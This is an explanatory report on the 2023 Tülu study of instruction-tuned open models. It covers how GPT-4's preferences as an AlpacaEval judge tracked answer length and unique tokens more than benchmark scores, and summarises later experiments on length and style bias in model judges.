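# The Tülu study of 2023: GPT-4's preferences, answer length and benchmark scores

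## How open chatbots were trained and graded in 2023

The Tülu study, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), is a comparison of open language models by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. They wanted to test the claim, which had spread that spring, that a small team could take a freely available model, train it a little further for a few hundred dollars, and end up with a chatbot about as good as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Most of the evidence for this came from model judges, which are language models used to pick the better of two answers. The researchers trained nearly forty models and graded them both on tests with known right answers and with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as judge. People also compared a few of the models.

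### The claim of parity with ChatGPT

Stanford's *Alpaca* was one of the early cheap models. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) trained the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on 52,000 requests and answers written by an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The project cost less than $600. Five of the researchers then compared the two models' answers blind, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to text-davinci-003's 89.

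Later in March, LMSYS, a group of university researchers, made a bolder claim in *Vicuna* (2023), which announced a 13-billion-parameter model with "90%* ChatGPT quality". The asterisk led to a note that called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The group had trained the model for about $300 on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. GPT-4 wrote the 80 test questions and marked the answers out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638 points against ChatGPT's 693, or 92%. The gap looks wider when counted by question, since GPT-4 rated ChatGPT's answer higher on 55% of the questions.

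*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) used the same 80 questions and the same kind of judge. Its largest model, Guanaco, reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score, averaged over both orders of presenting the two answers to GPT-4. Guanaco got 96.7% when ChatGPT's answer came first and 101.9% when its own came first.

Wang and colleagues cite LIMA as well as Vicuna as a source of the parity claim, but their complaint about model judges fits LIMA less well because crowd workers evaluated it first. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. The crowd workers found its answer as good as GPT-4's or better on 43% of 300 prompts. The researchers then repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as judge and got similar results.

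The claims also spread outside research. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) recount in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that many people in the technology industry came to believe the leading AI companies would soon have no advantage. Their own experiment, run at about the same time as the Tülu study, gave reason to doubt this. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the answers from the team's imitation of ChatGPT as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but training the model on broad collections of ChatGPT conversations did not improve its scores on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving.

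### Instruction tuning and the twelve datasets

A base model is a language model that has only been trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. When given a question, it may produce more questions instead of an answer. Instruction tuning trains the model further on pairs of requests and good answers so that it learns to follow requests.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) made pairs of instructions and answers by rewriting 62 existing datasets. For example, film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" become instruction data when the question "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" is added to each one, with the label as the answer. The researchers wrote ten such templates for every dataset.

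The training itself was the same for every dataset in the Tülu study. Wang and colleagues put each example into the form of a chat and adjusted the model to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = −Σ log p(tⱼ | t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to token tⱼ given all the tokens before it, and the sum covers only the tokens in the answers, not those in the requests. The loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to the example answers. Each answer ends with a stop marker, so the model learns from the examples how long an answer should be as well as what it should contain.

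The twelve datasets differ a good deal in that respect.

| Dataset | Origin of the answers | Examples | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperNI | Converted research datasets | 96,913 | 38.7 |
| CoT | Converted research datasets, with written-out reasoning | 100,000 | 53.2 |
| Flan V2 | Converted research datasets | 100,000 | 31.2 |
| Dolly | People (employees of the company Databricks) | 15,011 | 91.3 |
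| Open Assistant 1 | People (volunteers) | 34,795 | 212.5 |
| Self-instruct | GPT-3 | 82,439 | 29.3 |
| Unnatural Instructions | Davinci-002 | 68,478 | 23.6 |
| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 52,002 | 64.6 |
| Code-Alpaca | Davinci-003, on programming | 20,022 | 67.8 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 52,002 | 161.8 |
| Baize | ChatGPT in conversation with itself | 210,311 | 52.8 |
| ShareGPT | Various chatbots, replying to real users | 168,864 | 357.8 |

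The study prints these lengths without a unit, but its discussion of ShareGPT suggests tokens.

Flan V2 comes from *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023), which merged the most popular earlier collections of converted research data and added new templates. Its answers average 31 tokens, as one would expect when many are labels or short phrases. Open Assistant comes from *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), for which more than 13,000 volunteers wrote both sides of the conversations, often looking things up before replying. Its answers average 213 tokens, nearly seven times as many as Flan V2's, even though the guidelines asked for concise answers.

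The text in the remaining seven datasets comes from OpenAI's GPT models, or mostly from them in the case of ShareGPT. For Alpaca, Taori and colleagues started from 175 pairs written by people and had text-davinci-003 generate more like them. They noticed that the resulting model typically gave shorter answers than ChatGPT, and attributed this to text-davinci-003's short answers. GPT4-Alpaca keeps Alpaca's requests but replaces the answers with GPT-4's, which raises the average answer length from 65 to 162. ShareGPT, the kind of data used to train Vicuna, has the longest answers of all the datasets, with an average of 358.

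Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on each of the twelve datasets separately. They also made two mixtures. One combined the human-made sets Flan V2, CoT, Dolly and Open Assistant. The other added GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT, for a total of roughly 490,000 examples, about a third of them from ShareGPT. The Tülu models are the LLaMA models trained on this larger mixture. The researchers trained the 30- and 65-billion-parameter LLaMA models only on ShareGPT and on each mixture, again separately. To test how much the base model matters, they also trained Meta's newer LLaMA-2, OPT and Pythia on the Tülu mixture. The OPT and Pythia models had about 7 billion parameters and had initially been trained on far less text.

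### The five benchmarks

A benchmark is a test with known right answers. The study's main comparison used five.

- MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level, which students gathered from free sources online, according to Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*.
- GSM tests arithmetic reasoning with school word problems that take several steps. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, wrote 8,500 of them, and the Tülu study used 200.
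- BBH, short for BIG-Bench Hard, tests general reasoning with 23 tasks on which, as *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains, the best earlier model had not beaten the average human rater.
- TyDiQA tests reading in 11 languages: the model gets a passage and has to find the answer to a question in it.
- Codex-Eval, the study's name for HumanEval, tests programming with 164 short Python functions that the model has to complete so that they work.

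None of these benchmarks perfectly measures the skill it is meant to test. In BBH's task on naming geometric shapes, for example, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) points out that three "L" commands in the drawing instructions always mean a triangle, so a model can get the answer without working out the shape. But on all five benchmarks, length alone doesn't raise an answer's score. For GSM, the researchers graded only the last number in the response. On TyDiQA, extra words can even lower the score, which measures how closely the words of the answer match those of the reference.

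### AlpacaEval and the win rate

Benchmarks of this kind leave out most of what people ask a chatbot for, such as résumé advice or fan fiction, where no single answer is right. For these open-ended requests, the study used *AlpacaEval* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which has 805 prompts from five earlier test sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala (another LLaMA chatbot), 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness set, and the 80 Vicuna questions.

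The model under test answers each prompt, at a length of up to 8,192 tokens. The software pairs this answer with one from a fixed baseline model, text-davinci-003 (Davinci-003 for short), and decides at random which of the two comes first, which guards against the order effect that moved Guanaco's score. It then sends the prompt and both answers to GPT-4 with an instruction to rank them by preference. GPT-4 runs at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from its output. Wang and colleagues also fixed the judge to one dated version of GPT-4, labelled 0314, so that others could reproduce the scores. (Later versions of AlpacaEval have a different baseline and a different judge.)

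The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the tested model's answer to the baseline's. Identical answers count as half a win for each side, so Davinci-003 would score 50% against itself. Suppose a test had eight prompts, and GPT-4 preferred the new model on five and Davinci-003 on two, while the answers to the last were identical. The win rate would be (5 + 0.5) / 8, or about 69%. On the full set, 483 wins out of 805 make 60%, with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points due to the limited number of prompts.

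A win rate counts narrow and overwhelming preferences equally, so a rate of 90% shows that the judge usually preferred the model, but not how strongly. The rate also depends on the opponent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models only with Davinci-003 may favour those that happen to avoid its particular weaknesses. Short answers could well be one of those weaknesses.

There was a reasonable case for using GPT-4 as a judge. Li and colleagues had tested their standard GPT-4 judge on about 650 pairs of answers, each also judged by four crowd workers. The judge agreed with the majority of the workers 69% of the time, while a single worker agreed with the other three 66% of the time. The judge cost about $14 per thousand comparisons, against $300 for crowd workers. But the judge tended to prefer longer answers. When one answer was more than 30 characters longer than the other, it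 chose the longer one 68% of the time. The crowd workers did so 64% of the time, so their verdicts were not a neutral standard either. The documentation warned users that the leaderboard might favour models with long outputs.

### Unique tokens, r and R²

Wang and colleagues looked at this leaning through a related quantity, the number of unique tokens, meaning the number of different tokens in an answer. Take the question of how to keep bread fresh, and count whole words as tokens for simplicity. One answer might be:

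> Keep it dry. Keep it cool. Keep it dry and keep it cool.

This has 13 words but only five different ones: "keep", "it", "dry", "cool" and "and". Another might be:

> Store the loaf in a paper bag, or slice and freeze half today.

This also has 13 words, and all 13 are different, so the measure goes up with variety of wording. It also goes up with length, since a second sentence of advice would almost certainly add new words, and you can't tell from a high count alone whether variety or length produced it. The count doesn't measure the quality of the advice either, since bad advice such as "Store the loaf in a hot oven, or soak and refreeze half today" also scores 13.

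The researchers averaged the count over all of a model's answers and compared this average with the model's win rate. They used Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which describes how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relationship. If each model is plotted as a point, an r of 1 means that all the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 means that there is no straight-line trend, and −1 means that they all lie on a falling line.

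In an invented example, four models average 20, 40, 60 and 80 unique tokens and have win rates of 10, 30, 20 and 40%. The means are 50 tokens and 25%, so the models differ from them by −30, −10, 10 and 30 tokens and by −15, 5, −5 and 15 percentage points. Multiplying each model's two differences and adding the products gives 450 − 50 − 50 + 450 = 800. The squared differences add up to 2,000 for tokens and 500 for win rates, and the square root of the product of these sums is √(2,000 × 500) = 1,000. Dividing 800 by 1,000 gives r = 0.8. Models with more unique tokens mostly win more often, but the 40-token model has a higher win rate than the 60-token model.

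R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to another accounts for. With a single predictor it equals r squared, so in the example R² is 0.64, and the line accounts for 64% of the variation in win rates. A high R² doesn't mean that the judge favors longer answers, because if better-trained models happened to write longer answers, r would be high even with a judge that ignored length.

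In the study's correlation between unique tokens and win rate (r = 0.96), each point is one model's average over hundreds of prompts. The correlation can be this high even if GPT-4 often picked the shorter answer on individual prompts.

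## What the Tülu study found about GPT-4's preferences

In the Tülu study, the models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose almost linearly with the number of unique tokens in their answers. Win rates correlated much more weakly with scores on knowledge and mathematics tests, but they did correlate with scores on some other tests, including coding.

### The correlation and the dummy judge

GPT-4 kept preferring the models trained on ShareGPT, so Wang and colleagues looked for the reason. Among the LLaMA models with 13 billion parameters, they found a correlation of 0.96 between the average number of unique tokens in a model's answers and its win rate. They took this as a sign that preference scores don't necessarily reflect only a model's abilities, though they did not believe that GPT-4 was "merely counting unique tokens", since it does well on so many other tasks.

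The researchers then built a dummy judge that only counts unique tokens. For each prompt, it compares the tested model's answer with Davinci-003's and picks the one with more unique tokens. Its win rates for all the models, plotted against GPT-4's, lay close to a straight line (R² = 0.91), although they were generally higher than GPT-4's.

The overestimate shows that GPT-4 often rejected the answer with more unique tokens. If the dummy judge gave a model a win rate of 80% and GPT-4 gave it 60%, for example, this must have happened on at least 20% of the prompts. The straight line means only that these disagreements didn't change the models' ranking very much.

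Wang and colleagues concluded that the unique token count is "certainly a key preference" of GPT-4, though not the only one. The dummy judge can't support such a strong claim, because it uses the same answers as the original correlation and leaves the same doubt about the cause.

### Win rates beside benchmark scores

The table lists some of the study's scores in order of win rate. All the models are 13B except the one marked 65B, and all scores are percentages.

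| Training data | MMLU | GSM | Codex-Eval | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan V2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| SuperNI | 49.7 | 4.0 | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| Dolly | 45.6 | 18.0 | 31.0 | 13.7 |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| Baize | 43.7 | 10.0 | 28.7 | 21.9 |
| Human-made mixture | 50.2 | 38.5 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Tülu mixture | 49.3 | 40.5 | 35.9 | 56.5 |
| Open Assistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
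| Tülu mixture, 65B | 59.2 | 59.0 | 49.4 | 61.8 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 16.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 70.5 |

The model trained on Flan V2 has the best MMLU score of all the 13B models and the worst win rate. Open Assistant's model scores 43.3 on MMLU, compared with 50.6 for Flan V2's, but its win rate is 18 times as high. Larger models don't always have higher win rates either. The 13B model trained on ShareGPT beats the 65B Tülu model on win rate by 70.5 to 61.8, but solves only 27% of the school mathematics problems, compared with Tülu's 59%.

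*QLoRA* reported the same mismatch at about the same time, using a different form of grading. Of its eight instruction datasets, Flan V2 produced the 13B model with the highest MMLU score (51.4) and the lowest score with GPT-4 as judge (47.0% of ChatGPT's score). The model trained on the Open Assistant data scored 46.4 on MMLU and 90.4% with the judge. The two studies aren't wholly separate, because Pagnoni, one of the QLoRA researchers, gave the Tülu team its copy of Flan V2.

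A few striking pairs like these can be found even when two measures are fairly well correlated overall. Wang and colleagues don't report the correlation between win rates and benchmark scores, so the values of r below were calculated for this report from their published scores for the 14 instruction-tuned 13B models. The last two rows use safety tests that the study ran alongside its five main benchmarks. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer falsely, and ToxiGen uses prompts designed to draw out toxic text about 14 groups of people.

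| Test | Correlation with win rate |
|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 0.28 |
| GSM (school mathematics) | 0.34 |
| BBH (general reasoning) | 0.44 |
| TyDiQA (reading in 11 languages) | −0.61 |
| Codex-Eval (programming) | 0.74 |
| TruthfulQA (share of answers both truthful and informative) | 0.86 |
| ToxiGen (share of toxic answers) | −0.84 |

With only 14 models, a correlation has to be above about 0.53 or below about -0.53 to differ from zero at the usual 5% level. The correlations for knowledge, mathematics and general reasoning fall short of this, though there may still be a relation. The MMLU correlation also drops to 0.12 if just one model is removed, the one trained on Self-instruct, which did very badly on both measures.

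GPT-4's preferences are therefore related to benchmark ability in coding, though the reason is less clear. The untuned model scored 28.6 on Codex-Eval, but training it on SuperNI cut the score to 12.9, and training it on Flan V2 cut it to 16.8. The answers in both datasets are mostly very short. Perhaps a model that has learned to answer in a few words is bad at both writing whole functions and giving advice. The two safety results may partly reflect where the data came from, since models trained to imitate a cautious chatbot become cautious too.

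The negative correlation for TyDiQA probably has little to do with reading ability, because extra words can lower the score even when the model has found the answer.

All these correlations compare different training data on the same base model. Across base models trained on the same data, win rates and knowledge are correlated. Among the four models of about 7 billion parameters trained on the Tülu mixture, Pythia and OPT had win rates of 23.5 and 25.9 and MMLU scores of 34.8 and 32.6, while LLaMA and LLaMA-2 had win rates of 48.6 and 57.3 and MMLU scores of 44.8 and 49.2. Because all four learned from the same example answers, their own answers are unlikely to have differed enough in length to explain a doubling of the win rate. GPT-4's preferences apparently did reflect the higher quality of the better base models' answers.

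### What people preferred

The human evaluation covered far fewer models. Wang and colleagues recruited 18 annotators, who were researchers at the Allen Institute or students at the University of Washington, and used 332 prompts from the Self-Instruct and Vicuna parts of AlpacaEval. The annotators compared the 65B Tülu model separately with ChatGPT, the 7B Tülu model and a 65B LLaMA trained only on the human-made mixture.

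The annotators saw the two answers in random order without the models' names, and the researchers encouraged them to look things up. They first decided whether each answer was acceptable on its own, meaning that it answered the request, had no significant errors and didn't repeat itself. Then they chose the more helpful answer or declared a tie, and marked any preference as slight or clear.

To see how much such judgments depend on the person, the researchers had two annotators judge each of 119 examples. Agreement was 0.84 on acceptability and 0.72 on preference, counting half a point when only one of the two annotators called a tie. The researchers warned that these judgments were quite subjective, and doubted that earlier studies with few examples were reliable.

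Wang and colleagues write in the paper's abstract that human preferences, like GPT-4's, fail to reflect differences in ability that benchmarks expose. This doesn't fit well with their section on the human evaluation, where they report that people's verdicts largely agreed with both AlpacaEval and the benchmarks.

Much of the disagreement comes from which models people compared. ChatGPT beats the 65B Tülu model on win rate and on four of the five benchmarks, and the 7B Tülu model trails the 65B one on everything, so a human preference for the stronger model in either pair agrees with both kinds of test. Only the comparison with the 65B model trained on the human-made mixture could show whether people's preferences follow win rate or the benchmarks. Those two models are almost level on MMLU (59.2 for Tülu, 60.4 for the other) and on GSM (59 and 60), but Tülu leads in coding and has a far higher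 win rate, 61.8 to 43.4. People also preferred Tülu, by what the researchers call a large margin. Of the three results, only this one supports the abstract, and it suggests that people and GPT-4 liked something that MMLU and GSM don't measure.

GPT-4 gave the 7B Tülu model a higher win rate than the 65B model trained on human-made data, 48.6 to 43.4. The gap is about two standard errors, so it isn't overwhelming. But the annotators found the 65B model's answers acceptable more often, and it also scored higher on MMLU (60.4 to 44.8) and GSM (60 to 25). Neither GPT-4 nor the annotators compared these two models side by side. Wang and colleagues think the larger model gave acceptable answers more reliably, even if they weren't especially good, a difference that a judge would miss by only picking winners.

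The annotators did not compare ShareGPT's 13B model with the 65B Tülu, or Flan V2's with Open Assistant's, the pairs where win rates and benchmarks differ most, so it is unknown whether people would have agreed with GPT-4 on them. The human ratings in *QLoRA* give some reason to doubt it. Crowd workers ranked the 7B Guanaco third of eight chatbots and GPT-4 ranked it last, though the two rankings as a whole had a moderate correlation of 0.55. AIMS's *Tulu Human Evaluation* lists the Tülu team's public acceptability judgments answer by answer.

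### Whether length is the cause

These results don't show that the models won because their answers were long, since Wang and colleagues never varied length by itself. The datasets also differed in their requests, their subjects and who wrote the answers.

The length of the training answers is a good predictor of the win rate. Across the 12 single datasets, answer length has a correlation of about 0.91 with the win rate of the 13B model trained on each dataset (again calculated here from the published figures). Without ShareGPT, which has very long answers, the correlation is 0.93.

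Two of the three datasets with the longest answers came from strong chatbots, which makes it hard to separate the effect of length from that of quality. GPT4-Alpaca comes closest to a controlled comparison because it has the same requests as Alpaca. The model trained on GPT4-Alpaca won 63.1% of the time, compared with 21.9% for the model trained on Alpaca. But GPT-4's answers were probably better as well as longer, so either could explain the higher win rate. GPT-4 was also the judge, and may have favored answers that resembled its own.

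Two other datasets make it harder to attribute the win rates only to who wrote the training answers. ChatGPT wrote Baize's answers and the weaker Davinci-003 wrote Alpaca's, but both sets of answers are short, and the models trained on them had the same win rate. Volunteers wrote Open Assistant's long answers without help from a stronger model, and the model trained on them had a win rate of 58.1%. Length seems to explain much of the difference among these few datasets, but it doesn't predict their order by itself. Dolly's answers are longer on average than Alpaca's, and Open Assistant's are longer than GPT4-Alpaca's, but in both cases the model trained on the longer answers won less often.

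A more basic objection is that the short answers may have lost because they were worse. A model trained on film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" may well reply to a request for résumé advice with a single phrase. A person would reject that answer too, and nobody would call that a bias. A preference for longer answers is a bias only to the extent that it exceeds the value of the extra text, and measuring that requires knowing how good the answers were apart from their length. The study has no such measure for open-ended prompts, except for the four models in the human evaluation.

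Wang and colleagues say GPT-4 prefers "long, diverse generations", but a count of unique tokens can't separate length from variety. Testing whether GPT-4 would have rewarded answers padded with repetition requires experiments that change one answer at a time, which other researchers have since run.

The figure of 0.96 also comes from an unusual group of models, whose training answers differed so much in length that length could easily matter. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) repeats the dummy test on stronger chatbots, with GPT-4 Turbo as the real judge and a dummy that always picks the longer answer. The correlation between the two judges' scores was only 0.40, for an R² of about 0.16. In this group, even versions of GPT-3.5 with win rates of around 20% wrote 285 to 401 tokens on average, so none of them was losing because its answers were too short to be complete.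 Among the top models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a version of GPT-4o had nearly the same win rate, although GPT-4o's answers were 23% longer.

Some small models on AlpacaEval don't fit the pattern of longer answers winning more often. *REInstruct* (2024) lists six, all with 7 billion parameters. Guanaco has the longest answers and the lowest win rate, 46.6%. Two versions of Vicuna wrote answers of nearly the same length and won 64.4% and 76.8% of the time. Six models are too few to measure how closely length and win rate are related, but they show that longer answers don't guarantee a high win rate.

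### Style without knowledge

Gudibande and colleagues, who trained models to imitate ChatGPT, reached a related conclusion at the same time by measuring style directly. They compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. When ChatGPT used a list, untuned LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the model trained on the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. The correlation between the model's answer lengths and ChatGPT's rose from −0.11 to 0.62. Two separate samples of ChatGPT's own answers have a correlation of only 0.67, so the imitation model matched ChatGPT's answer lengths almost as closely as a second sample from ChatGPT would.

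However, the 13B model's score on Natural Questions, a test of facts about Wikipedia topics, fell from 20 to 15 after training on the broad collection of ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT scored 31. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine learning method in ChatGPT's format, with an overview, a list and a summary, but got everything wrong. Gudibande and colleagues think that crowd workers without special knowledge or much time miss such errors. When the researchers used GPT-4 as a judge, it showed the same trends as the crowd workers, and they suggested that it may share some human biases.

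The mismatch that the Tülu study found is what one would expect if a model can learn ChatGPT's style without its knowledge and judges reward that style. But the results don't support the stronger claim that training on ChatGPT's answers teaches only style. After training on ShareGPT, the 13B LLaMA's GSM score rose from 14.5 to 27, and its MMLU score with no examples in the prompt rose from 42.3 to 49.3.

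Most of that second gain may have come from the model learning how to answer questions in MMLU's format, rather than from new knowledge. With five solved examples in the prompt, as in Gudibande and colleagues' tests, the MMLU score rose only from 46.4 to 47.7. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' view that a little fine-tuning mainly helps a model bring out what it already knows. The full Tülu mixture produced larger gains, raising the five-example score to 51.9 and the GSM score to 40.5, but the resulting model's win rate was 14 points below that of the model trained on ShareGPT alone.

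## Whether judges reward length, information or style

The Tülu study's correlation of 0.96 does not explain why longer answers won, because the models differed in many ways besides length. Researchers have since tested judges by deliberately changing the answers. In experiments from 2024, GPT-4 models preferred detailed answers to brief ones but marked down answers that were long only because of repetition or irrelevant detail. In later tests, many judges also favored headings and bullet points, and some favored padding that added no facts.

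### Repetition, padding and detail

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) used a late-2023 version of GPT-4 to write both ordinary answers to AlpacaEval's prompts and answers altered by special instructions, and then to judge between the two. An alteration that made no difference would therefore have a win rate of 50%.

When the researchers pasted the ordinary answer three times in a row, its win rate fell below 50%. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost, as did illogical, self-contradictory and offensive ones. But when the researchers changed only how much detail they asked for, detailed answers did best, followed by ordinary ones and then brief ones.

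A judge that rewarded length itself would have chosen the tripled answer. The Tülu team's dummy judge, which counts unique tokens, would have scored a tie because repetition adds no new words. Irrelevant details usually do add new words, so GPT-4's preference for answers without them suggests that it wasn't following the unique token count either. Still, three identical copies are an obvious fault, and a judge could reject them but reward subtler padding.

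Hu and colleagues explain their results by splitting the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts:

Q(z | x) ∝ D(z | x) + H(z | x)

Here x is the request and z is the answer. D, or desirability, is the probability that the judge finds the answer acceptable. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and tone, but not on length. H, or information mass, is the answer's conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of it a reader could not have predicted. Pasting in a second copy of the answer leaves H unchanged, because the copy is completely predictable, but lowers D. Adding a relevant new point raises H. The answer with the higher Q wins the comparison.

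The researchers state the sum as an assumption, and their experiments don't test it. The win rate fell when they lowered D and kept H about the same, and it rose with H. Multiplying D by H would predict the same results, but a sum also lets enough detail make up for a D of zero, when the answer is completely unacceptable. Conditional entropy also measures how unpredictable an answer is, not how useful, so a string of random words would have a high H. Because H rises with length, a request for more detail changes both, so the judge may have valued the extra facts or just the look of a thorough answer.

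An instruction to be detailed, relevant and logical raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%, and GPT-3.5's win rate against those same answers from 15% to 30%. The answers may well have become more useful, but the win rates rose without any change in what either model knew.

### Rewriting one model's answers

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of rewriting a model's answers in several ways. The answers came from a fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, responding to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard. In this test, which comes from the same project as *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, a judge compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the judge and also did most of the rewriting. The researchers themselves made the versions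 with factual errors, changing one important fact in each answer.

| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Less varied wording ("bland") | 8% |
| One fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The losses are relative to the original score, so a score of 40 would drop to about 15 if the model's answers were compressed.

The paper doesn't define "bland", but by elimination it must be the rewrite for which the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to use "as few unique words as possible". If so, variety of wording mattered much less to the judge than length did. This helps to separate the two, which a count of unique tokens mixes together. But the published sample weakens this conclusion, because GPT-4o-mini changed "receives" to "gets" and trimmed a few phrases but left most of the vocabulary alone. A really repetitive answer might have lost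 far more than 8%.

The 63% can't be attributed to length alone either, because the compressed answers also lost content and formatting. GPT-4o-mini's instructions for compression included removing helpful tips, commentary and code comments, and turning lists into blocks of text.

Feuer and colleagues conclude from the 13% that judges are lenient on major factual errors. In their sample, the error is a single reversed sentence in an answer of several hundred words. The score doesn't show whether the judge detected such errors and gave them little weight or failed to detect them.

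The same researchers tried to raise a model's score by adding genuine references to its answers. This made the answers longer, but the score fell by 49% when the references came at the end and by 48% when they were spread through the text. The judge's output often described the references as unnecessary. Like GPT-4 in Hu and colleagues' experiment, the judge did not reward extra text that had little to do with the request.

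In another experiment, four judges rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. They had explicit instructions not to favor longer answers. On average across the judges, the models' overall scores had a correlation of 0.999 with their style scores, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness and only 0.11 with conciseness. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges put style first. But each judge gave all its ratings in one reply, so its general impression of an answer could have influenced its style rating. It is clearer that conciseness had almost no effect on the verdict, even though it was one of the five listed criteria.

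### Training on the longest answers

The Tülu study found that models trained on long answers won more often. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, applied this finding by training Llama-2 models on only the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. With GPT-4 as judge, the 7B version beat a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 hand-picked examples on 46% of prompts and lost on 28%. It also beat a model trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. Results were similar with Google's PaLM-2 as judge.

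The length of the models' own answers doesn't explain these results well. The LIMA model's answers were about as long as the winner's. In a test with a different base model, Mistral 7B, the researchers prompted the model trained on all of Alpaca to write more, until its answers averaged 197 tokens. The model trained on the longest examples still won, with answers averaging 184 tokens.

They also forced longer answers from the Llama-2 model trained on all of Alpaca by blocking its stop marker for the first 150 tokens. It lost again, but this is weaker evidence, because a model forced to continue after finishing its answer is likely to ramble.

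The researchers doubled the maximum length for their best 7B model on a later version of AlpacaEval, where the opponent is GPT-4 Turbo and small models rarely win. The model's answers became 38% longer on average, and its win rate went from 7.88% to 7.83%. By contrast, having GPT-3.5 improve the 1,000 training answers raised the original model's win rate from 3.2% to 6.0%, while its answers became slightly shorter.

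People agreed with the judges in the one comparison they made. Told to ignore length, they preferred the model trained on the longest examples to the one trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 judgments. Training on long examples apparently improved the model's answers, perhaps because those examples are more complete than Alpaca's typical answer of a sentence or two.

The researchers also tested the models on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The untuned Llama-2 7B averaged 53.1%, the LIMA model 55.9%, and the model trained on the improved long answers 56.4%. The judges also liked that last model best, so preference and benchmark scores can rise together. But the model trained on the original long answers scored only about one point higher than the untuned model, and GPT-4 still preferred it to the LIMA model, which did nearly two points better on the benchmarks.

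### When preferences and benchmarks agree

Feuer and colleagues found a case where a model's score from an LLM judge rose while its score on tests with known answers fell. They used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, usually after instruction tuning. They applied the most common method, DPO, to a Llama 3 model already tuned on a dataset called Magpie. Its score on Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, rose from 18.0 to 40.8. Its world knowledge score on SOS-Bench, their collection of 19 existing benchmarks, fell from 23.6 to 21.8.

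The higher judge score came with a real gain in safety, where the model's score rose from 43.9 to 48.9. Still, Arena-Hard alone would not have revealed the loss of knowledge. Models tuned on two other datasets showed the same pattern, with smaller gains on Arena-Hard. One of these datasets was the successor to the Tülu mixture. Before DPO, the model trained on it had the best scores of the three for knowledge, instruction following and safety, but the lowest score from the judge.

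The researchers also compared rankings of eight leading models. The rankings from HELM and LiveBench, two large collections of tests with known answers, had a correlation of 0.94. Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking built from users' votes between two anonymous answers. The correlations between the two kinds of ranking were lower. HELM had a correlation of 0.40 with Arena-Hard and 0.68 with Chatbot Arena, while LiveBench had correlations of 0.51 and 0.65. Users' votes therefore also differed from the tests with known answers, though apparently less than the model judge's verdicts did.

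With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. All eight were also strong, and comparing models of similar ability lowers a correlation even if the tests stay the same.

To see why, suppose that a model's benchmark score and its win rate each consist of its general ability plus something that only one of the tests picks up, such as a knack for multiple-choice questions or a pleasing style. If these extra parts are unrelated to each other and to ability, and vary equally, then

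r = (variance of ability) / (variance of ability + variance of the extra part)

Among models that range from very weak to very strong, ability might have a variance of 400 and the extra part a variance of 100, which gives r = 400/500 = 0.8. Among the best models alone, the variance of ability might be only 25, and r drops to 25/125 = 0.2, even though the judge and the benchmark are as good as before. This may be why win rates in the Tülu study tracked MMLU scores more closely across different base models than across models that shared one.

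However, a narrow range of ability can't fully explain Feuer and colleagues' figures. HELM and LiveBench agreed almost perfectly on the same eight models, so the models differed enough in ability for two good tests to rank them alike. Arena-Hard's scores must reflect a good deal that the benchmarks don't measure, whether style or some kind of usefulness.

### Length and formatting in 2026

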